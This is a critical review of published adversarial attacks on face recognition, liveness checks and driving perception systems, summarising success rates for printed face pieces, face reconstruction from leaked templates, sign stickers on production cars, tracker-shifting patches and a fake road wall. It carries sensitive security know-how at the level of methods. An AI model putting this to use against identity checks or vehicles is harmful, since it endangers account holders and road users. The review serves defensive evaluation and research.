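*Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (Byun, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tests whether face photographs altered to make one model give the wrong answer also cause errors in other models. At each step, the software places the current picture on a virtual pillow, renders the pillow from a random angle in random light, and calculates how to change the picture's pixels so that the attack still works. A picture that succeeds even when bent and badly lit should depend less on the quirks of a single model.

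They used 500 pairs of faces from LFW and had full access to one version of ArcFace. They had no access to the three target models and did not query them while making the edits. The table shows the success rates of their strongest method with the pillow and of the closest method without it.

| Target model | Impersonation, without pillow | Impersonation, with pillow | Dodging, without pillow | Dodging, with pillow |
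|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurricularFace | 61.4% | 73.0% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| ArcFace, smaller network | 51.4% | 63.0% | 71.2% | 85.2% |
| FaceNet | 71.4% | 84.2% | 92.0% | 97.2% |

The pillow improved every result. Dodging worked better than impersonation even though the researchers allowed it only half as much change to each pixel (8 instead of 16 on a 0–255 scale). The main text doesn't give the verification threshold, so the rates are hard to interpret.

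The attack also needed a wide enough range of angles. In tests with image classifiers, rotating the pillow by up to 5 degrees gave a success rate of 8.1% on one target model, compared with 31.6% for up to 35 degrees and 30.1% for up to 45. Yuan and Zhang found a similar limit for their patches. Classifiers trained to resist attacks were much harder to fool, and the strongest version of the method fooled the two tested at most 4.6% and 8.7% of the time. Byun and colleagues did not test face models trained this way.

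In this work, the pillow exists only during the optimisation, and the result is a flat picture with faint noise. The attack would therefore suit someone who can upload an image file but not someone standing in front of a camera. *RenderBender* lists the work among attacks on the textures of 3D objects, although nobody wore or carried an object.

### Faces rebuilt from leaked templates

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's attack starts from a stolen face template, so the attacker never needs to see the victim. They trained a network to turn a template into a 3D face, using 70,000 face photographs from the internet with a tenth set aside for checking. A form of neural radiance field then renders the face from any angle.

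The recognition models compare flat pictures, so the attacker also has to choose a viewing angle. The software renders the face from 121 angles, up to 45 degrees to the side and 30 degrees up or down, and keeps the picture whose template is closest to the stolen one. If the attacker has full access to the leaked system's model, the software can use gradients to find a better angle.

The researchers defined five levels of attacker knowledge. At the easiest level, the attacker has full access to the leaked system's model and attacks the same system. At the hardest, the leaked system, the target system and the model used to train the reconstruction are all different. In every case the attacker has full access to at least one face recognition model.

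They then showed the pictures to the cameras of three phones, on a tablet or printed on ordinary paper. The table gives the success rates for an iPhone 12 with templates leaked from ArcFace, when each target accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people as the same person. The faces come from MOBIO, a set of pictures of 150 people taken with mobile devices. All the rates are multiples of 1/210, which suggests that each comes from 210 attempts.

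| Target model | Access to the leaked system's model | Picture fed in directly | Tablet screen | Printed photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Full | 89.5% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Swin | Full | 77.1% | 72.9% | 71.4% |
| RepVGG | Full | 55.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ArcFace | Limited | 62.9% | 54.8% | 51.9% |
| Swin | Limited | 50.0% | 47.1% | 49.5% |
| RepVGG | Limited | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |

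With limited access, the attacker can obtain templates from the leaked system's model but cannot see how the model works.

Printing the picture reduced its effect only slightly, unlike most of the printed car patterns. Choosing the angle helped printed photographs most. With full access, searching the 121 angles raised the success rate against ArcFace from 65.2% to 82.9% for printed photographs, but only from 84.3% to 86.7% for pictures fed in directly.

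The success rate also depended on the match threshold. In a separate test with pictures fed in directly and no angle search, 95.7% of the reconstructed faces got past ArcFace with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in 100, and 82.9% did with it set for one in 1,000.

These pictures act as likenesses of a person, in that they also fool models the attacker never used. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that more accurate models were generally more vulnerable. On LFW, with templates leaked from ArcFace and full access, the rebuilt faces fooled ElasticFace 70.4% of the time and RepVGG 21.4%. RepVGG's lower rate is weak evidence that it is safer, since it also rejected 41.9% of genuine pairs.

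The phones served only as cameras, and the systems had no liveness check, so the results don't apply to face unlock on those phones. A real photograph would probably have worked even better, since ArcFace accepted 99.98% of genuine MOBIO pairs at the same threshold. Template inversion therefore seems most useful to an attacker who can't easily find photographs of the target, or who has stolen a whole database and wants to process it automatically. Unlike a password, a face is also hard to change after a leak.

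*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) uses an image generator to rebuild faces, including from systems designed to protect the privacy of stored faces. *CLIP-FTI* (2025) also controls individual facial attributes, and its reconstructions reportedly transfer between models better than earlier ones. Both methods produce likenesses, so a recognition model alone is unlikely to stop them.

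### Printed face pieces

The survey by Wei and colleagues lists earlier physical attacks that used eyeglasses, stickers on hats, makeup and projected light. Yang and colleagues tested their method, AT3D, against both commercial recognition and commercial liveness checks, with 50 pairs of attackers and victims. The seven earlier methods they compare it with had 3 to 30 physical tests each, and none covered both types of commercial system.

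The researchers wanted a piece of a 3D face that the attacker could wear, that would match the victim and that would look like part of a real face. Moving every point of the surface separately gave rough shapes that transferred poorly to other recognition models. They therefore optimised the 224 numbers that a statistical model of human faces uses to describe shape, expression and colour. The result always resembles a face, which limits how much the optimisation can overfit to one recognition model.

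The first tests used rendered pieces on 400 pairs of people, with full access to ArcFace and none to the commercial services. The table gives the success rates for impersonation on one of those services, which is unnamed.

| Part of the face covered | Flat patch | 3D piece, each point optimised | 3D piece, face model optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 16.25% | 28.00% | 53.75% |
| Eyes and nose | 36.25% | 75.00% | 87.00% |
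| Area under a respirator mask | 8.75% | 32.00% | 50.25% |

The advantage over flat patches probably comes partly from likeness to the victim. Optimising the face model starts from the victim's own features, whereas the flat patches could alter the picture only by a limited amount. In another test, with full access to a different model, the success rate on a commercial service was 41.5% when starting from the attacker's features and 84.75% when starting from the victim's.

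Optimisation clearly has an effect, because pieces that started from random noise still succeeded 45.25% of the time. But none of the reported tests used an unoptimised copy of the victim's eyes and nose. Without that control, we can't tell how much AT3D improves on an ordinary partial mask.

Yang and colleagues set each published model's threshold to the value that made it most accurate on LFW. This treats false matches and missed matches as equally serious. A bank would probably set a stricter threshold. The researchers don't give the thresholds of the commercial services.

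### Results on commercial products

The researchers then printed a piece for each of the 50 pairs, and volunteers wore them. The recognition services were from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, and the liveness services were FaceID (a Face++ product), SenseID, Tencent and Aliyun. The researchers did not disclose which result belongs to which company. The four devices were two phones and two access control systems, all unnamed.

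| Product | What the test measured | Without the piece | With the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition service 1 | Mean similarity to victim | 22.21 | 82.45 |
| Recognition service 2 | Mean similarity to victim | 8.50 | 84.20 |
| Recognition service 3 | Mean similarity to victim | 24.09 | 74.87 |
| Four liveness services | Accepted as live | Not stated | 46, 48, 41 and 48 of 50 |
| Device S-1 | Matched and accepted as live | Not stated | 23 of 50 |
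| Device S-2 | Matched and accepted as live | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Device S-3 | Matched and accepted as live | Not stated | 7 of 10 |
| Device S-4 | Matched and accepted as live | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

The recognition scores rose sharply, but mean similarity doesn't measure how often the system would accept a match. A mean of 82 could come from 50 scores of 82, or from 41 scores of 100 and nine of zero.

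Device S-1 is the only product with a stated threshold. It accepts scores above 70, and 33 of the 50 attackers reached that score. The liveness check stopped 10 of them, which leaves the 23 in the table. S-1 is probably an access control system, since the researchers could load the victims' details in batches and read the scores.

The other three devices were each tested on only 10 randomly chosen pairs. With so few pairs, a device that accepted 3 of 10 attackers could have a true acceptance rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that accepted 7 could have a rate from about 35% to 93%. This is too imprecise to show which device is safest. The test does show that the attack works on phones, because two of the four devices were phones and even the most resistant device accepted three attackers.

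The researchers could not inspect any of these products, a limit that has caused much more trouble for attacks on commercial cars. But the test conditions favoured the attacker. The volunteers cooperated, and the team photographed each of them with a fixed camera before making the piece. The paper reports one outcome for each pair but not the number of attempts. It also describes "importing" the victims' information into the devices, which may mean some systems enrolled the victims from photographs. A phone that measures the depth of its owner's face would have more data to compare.

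### Official tests and later products

Yang and colleagues understandably withheld the makers and models of the devices to protect privacy, so nobody else can retest the same products or find out whether an update has stopped the attack. The 23 out of 50 result comes from one unnamed device in or before 2023 and is not a reliable estimate for a phone sold in 2026.

In September 2023, Ngan, Grother and Hom published NIST's first test of passive, software-only liveness checks in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. It covered 82 algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, the best ones caught most attacks, and combining several algorithms improved the results. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that ID R&D's algorithm missed almost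 no printed photographs or screen replays.

A check that good would probably have stopped most of Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's printed and displayed faces. But these are the best results from 82 algorithms, and many products may use weaker ones. Detecting photographs well also doesn't mean a check will detect a worn 3D piece, which isn't flat and leaves much of the attacker's real face visible.

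Testing has since become more demanding. Biometric Update reports that the passive check from the company Yoti was the first to pass a new Level 3 test by the laboratory iBeta. A pass is good evidence that a product can detect the fakes the laboratory tried, but weaker evidence that it can detect a piece optimised to get past it specifically.

### Depth cameras, guards and remote checks

All four devices in the AT3D test had depth cameras, and the two access control systems also had infrared cameras. The printed pieces got past every device at least three times, so depth sensing alone does not stop this attack. Depth sensing still makes an attack much more expensive, because the attacker needs a 3D piece made for one attacker and one victim instead of the sheet of paper that could work against an ordinary camera.

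The extra sensors may have helped. On S-1, 23 of the 33 attackers who matched (70%) also passed the liveness check, compared with 82% to 96% of all attackers on the liveness services. But the gap between S-1 and the strictest service could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues concentrated on liveness checks that don't ask the user to do anything. Blinking or wrinkling the nose on request might be hard with a printed piece over the eyes and nose, but they didn't report testing this.

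A guard reduces the risk more than another camera would. Yang and colleagues write that their rendered pieces look more natural than those from the older method, but they didn't ask whether people would notice one on a stranger's face. An officer at a border gate who looks closely probably would. Nobody is there to notice at an unstaffed office door or when someone tries to unlock a stolen phone, although phones usually ask for a passcode after several failed attempts.

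Remote identity checks differ because the attacker owns the phone or computer and may be able to replace the camera's picture. A liveness check that looks for paper texture or screen glare would then have nothing to detect. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel criticise earlier studies for testing commercial liveness checks with reconstructed images that had not been photographed again, since the results don't show how a printed or displayed face would do. In a remote check, however, submitting such an image directly is a realistic attack, and the defence has to include proof that the picture came from a real camera. CITeR therefore recommends good information security throughout the system, as well as at the liveness check.

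## Tests on commercial cars and complete driving systems

Altered road signs have worked much less well against commercial cars than printed face pieces have against commercial phones and access control systems. Most tests on cars and driving systems used flat printed signs and patches, and none changed the shape or full texture of a 3D object, so their results apply to rendered scene edits only by analogy. The tests do show how a driving system responds to a vision model's mistakes, and much of that should also apply to a camouflaged car.

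### Altered signs and four production cars

Many new cars use a camera behind the windscreen to recognise road signs and display them to the driver. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four such cars. They were four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers don't reveal which result belongs to which car.

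The researchers printed stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using three published attacks called RP2, SIB and FTE. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they made a version of each sticker against each of two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They then drove past each sign three times and checked whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it.

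| Car | Sign | Stickers that hid the sign | Car remembered a sign after it disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. The two stickers that worked hid the stop sign from car 2 on all three drives. The rates in the original papers did not predict which stickers would work. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but failed every time, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two that worked.

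The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% is partly because most of the older papers counted video frames, while the car tests counted whole drives.

Three drives are also very few. A sticker that worked half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of failing on all three and the same chance of succeeding on all three. Wang and colleagues reply that each drive gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that the light would have changed during a much longer test. That is fair, but the two perfect scores still come from only six drives.

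They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. The figure includes every car the five brands sold, even those from the brand they didn't test, so "at least" seems too strong.

### How remembering a sign changes the result

To test the cars' memory, the researchers parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within 3 seconds of its disappearance.

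A long memory is useful because a speed limit applies only after the car has passed the sign, when the camera can no longer see it. It also means that an attacker has to hide the sign during the whole approach, because one good look is enough for the car to store it. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack works in each stretch with probability x. Then

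chance of hiding a real sign throughout = x^m

chance of showing a fake sign at least once = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign on 3% of approaches but gets a fake one accepted on 97%. If the attack works in 90% of stretches, it hides a real sign on 59% of approaches.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to the older attacks, with full access to the detectors. RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of frames but only 6.6% of approaches, and SIB in 87.1% of frames but only 45.1% of approaches. Another version of SIB, which makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none, succeeded in 87.6% of approaches. Fake signs therefore look like the greater danger, but the researchers didn't test them on the four cars.

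The formula treats the stretches as independent. But a sticker that works in one stretch may well work in the next, and the true chance of hiding a sign would then be higher than x^m.

Memory also can't explain the differences between the cars. The stickers fooled only car 2, even though car 1 was the only one that didn't keep signs in memory. Differences between the manufacturers' detectors probably mattered more, although four cars are too few to be sure.

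The low test speed put the attacker at a disadvantage. The researchers drove at 5 mph, the limit on the rooftop car park they used. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at that speed, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the car had about five times as long to detect and store the sign as it would on a normal street.

### Missed detections and missed stops

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, examined what happens after a detector misses a sign. In a complete driving system, a tracker links detections from one frame to the next, a planner decides what the car should do, and a controller operates the brakes and steering. The researchers put full-size printed stop signs beside a road, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each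 distance.

They then ran simulated drives at 25 to 35 mph and deleted stop-sign detections at random, at the rates they had measured. The simulated car used a common tracker, the planner from Apollo and the speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car cross the stop line, although the most effective one had caused the detector to miss the sign in 71.2% of cases. (The researchers counted only speeds at which the car reliably stopped for a plain sign.)

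The tracker explains part of this because, with Apollo's settings, it drops an object only after six misses in a row. If a detector misses the sign in 60% of frames at random, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is 0.6^6, or about 5%. At a miss rate of 95%, the chance is 74%.

The rest depends on where the misses occur. A car must see the sign before it reaches its braking distance:

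braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in most frames at 20 to 25 metres, but YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the car could stop in time.

The same problem affects vehicle camouflage. Many of the scale-model photographs represent distances of 5 to 12 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph would have to start braking for a stationary vehicle before it got that close, so camouflage that works only at that range would take effect too late to cause a crash.

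The 71.2% figure, from RP2 against YOLOv2, also shows why the unedited baseline matters. YOLOv2 couldn't detect even a plain sign beyond 20 metres. It missed the plain sign 66.4% of the time, averaged over the same distances as the 71.2% figure, so the stickers added only about 5 percentage points.

The absence of violations depends on hard braking. If the car decelerates at only 3.4 m/s², it needs 36 metres instead of 20 to stop from 35 mph, so it must detect the sign at a distance where the attacks work well. In a further test at that speed, FTE against YOLOv5 caused no violations with hard braking. With gentler braking, which passengers would presumably prefer, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system.

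Deleting detections at random may also make the attacks look weaker than they are. A tracker drops an object only after several consecutive misses, and real misses tend to be consecutive because neighbouring frames look similar.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. Older attacks gave every sign size equal weight during the optimisation. But a sign's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at steady speed sees small signs for much longer than large ones:

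weight of size s ∝ 1 ÷ s²

A size of 50 pixels therefore gets four times the weight of a size of 100 pixels. The second change was to optimise only for distances between where the sign first becomes detectable and the last point where the car can still stop. Together, the two changes raised the violation rate from zero to an average of about 70%, compared with 20% for the new weighting alone and 28% for the new range alone. Tracking had protected the simulated car largely because earlier attackers had not optimised for the distances that determine whether the car stops.

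Signs may also be unusually hard to attack. When a pedestrian wore a T-shirt printed to hide them from the detector, about 47% of simulated runs ended in a collision even without the redesign, and 82% did with it. The original shirt made YOLOv2 miss the pedestrian in 86.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, close to the braking distance. With YOLOv5 and the original shirt, no runs ended in a collision at 25 mph, but 60% did at 35 mph. The comparison has no figures for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it isn't clear how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

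### A patch that moves a car in the tracker

Tracking makes it harder to hide an object, but an attacker can also use the tracker to move one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, designed a patch for the back of a car that works in four steps:

1. The detector and tracker follow the car normally.
2. The patch suppresses the correct box and creates a similar one slightly to the side.
3. The tracker matches the shifted box to the existing track and estimates that the car is moving sideways.
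4. The track keeps drifting after the shifted box disappears, and the correct box is now too far away for the tracker to match it.

On recorded driving clips, the attack had to succeed in an average of only 2.8 frames, because the tracker carries the error into later frames. The attacker can make a parked car seem to enter the lane, which causes a needless stop, or make a car in the lane seem to leave it, which can cause a collision.

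For the physical test, Ma and colleagues put a 74-centimetre-square patch on a saloon. They filmed it using Apollo's camera settings and ran the clips through Apollo's detector and tracker. They had full access to the detector but none to the tracker's internals. The attack worked in 31 of 40 clips (77.5%), and the software made no such errors without the patch. The success rate was 85% on a sunny rooftop and 70% inside a car park.

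In what the paper calls real vehicle tests, the real vehicle was the target that carried the patch, and no self-driving car had to react to it. The researchers tested reactions in a simulator with Apollo, the driving system that Zhao and colleagues also used for their simulated collisions. Apollo crashed or stopped needlessly in 81.3% of 160 runs. These runs seem to start from tracks that the patch had already moved, since needless stops occurred in 90% to 100% of the runs based on the indoor clips, although the patch had worked in only 70% of those clips. If so, the chance that both steps succeed is nearer 63%.

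This is compatible with the failure of most stickers on commercial cars, because Ma and colleagues optimised their patch against the detector they attacked, while the sign stickers had to work on software nobody outside the company could inspect. The researchers didn't test a commercial car, and they leave open how well lidar or other sensors would protect against the attack. A lidar would still measure the car's true position, but a system that relies more on its cameras might not use that measurement.

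### Projected lines and a small robot car

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, by Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), reports attacks on a small research robot, rather than a commercial car, travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. Most of the attacks changed the robot's image files, software or network traffic. The only scene edit used a projector to cast false lane lines on the track five seconds into each 13-second run.

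Over ten runs, the false lines changed the steering value by an average of 0.27 on the paper's scale. A strong pixel attack changed it by 0.42, and overwriting the steering command changed it by 0.72. Nguyen and colleagues measure this change against the average steering value of a run without an attack, so an ordinary bend would also count towards it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how far the robot left its path.

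The projected false lines barely affected the robot's processing speed, whereas the pixel attack cut its frame rate by 68.5%. A monitor for slow software could therefore detect the pixel attack but would not detect the projected lines. The test used unoptimised lines and a robot with one camera and no defences, so the result is weak evidence about commercial cars.

### A wall printed to look like the road

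In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober published a video in which he drove a Tesla Model Y through a wall printed with a picture of the road ahead. The wall was a realistic scene edit, but it involved no optimisation. NDTV reports that he set the car to Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance mode, at 40 mph. Tesla sells a more advanced mode as Full Self-Driving (FSD). In the video's other tests, according to ZME Science, Autopilot avoided a child-sized dummy in clear conditions but hit it in fog and heavy rain, while a car with lidar detected it every time.

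Tesla supporters disputed the result. Futurism reports claims that Rober had switched Autopilot off just before the impact, that he should have used FSD, and that the lidar company Luminar had paid him. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) adds that critics objected to his use of several takes. Luminar supplied the other car, so it had an interest in the outcome.

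The footage addresses the first claim fairly well. It shows Autopilot switching on, then off again a fraction of a second before the crash, as Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* points out. In a post reproduced by The Express Tribune, Rober wrote that Autopilot disengaged 17 frames before the wall and that his feet weren't touching the pedals. At 30 frames per second, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph covers about 10 metres. Hard braking from that speed takes about 27 metres, so the car was already too close to stop when Autopilot switched off.

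Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test on a closed course with FSD on. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) identifies his cars as a 2022 Model Y and a 2025 Cybertruck. The Model Y, with Tesla's previous computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2, did not stop for the wall on any run, and Paul had to brake. Futurism quotes him as saying that the car's display showed the wall only when the car was almost touching it. Dnistran reports that the Cybertruck, with newer cameras, a newer computer and FSD version 13, stopped by itself every time.

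FSD was therefore not enough to protect the older car, but the two vehicles differed in too many ways to tell which difference helped the Cybertruck. A picture of a road lines up with the real road from only one viewpoint, so the mismatch may have been more obvious to the Cybertruck's cameras just because of their position. Dnistran considers such a wall extremely unlikely on a real road. Tesla has since released version 14 of FSD, so neither result necessarily applies to its current cars.

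### Malicious use and missing reports

The wall and sign tests were demonstrations. Accidental confusion of driving software has caused real crashes, including those in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. According to Electrek, the US road safety regulator NHTSA found that in those crashes Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than a second before impact. None of these studies or news reports describes anyone maliciously using an altered sign, patch or painted object to attack a car on a public road.

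Crash reports are weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A US federal order requires carmakers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes the crashes Tesla reported under this order. But if a car misses a speed limit sign and drives on safely, there is no crash to report.

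Crash reports may not help much in detecting attacks either. Electrek writes that Tesla reported a record 207 Autopilot and FSD crashes in a single month, with 99.9% of the narratives redacted. Without the narrative, an outsider can't check whether anything about the scene was odd. Even an investigator with full access might attribute a missed object to ordinary error, since detectors also miss unaltered cars and signs. An attacker could also remove a sticker before anyone examined it. Identity services can count attacks more easily because they can keep the pictures people submit.

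An attacker may also have little reason to use an optimised pattern. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it, which requires no knowledge of the software and works on human drivers too.
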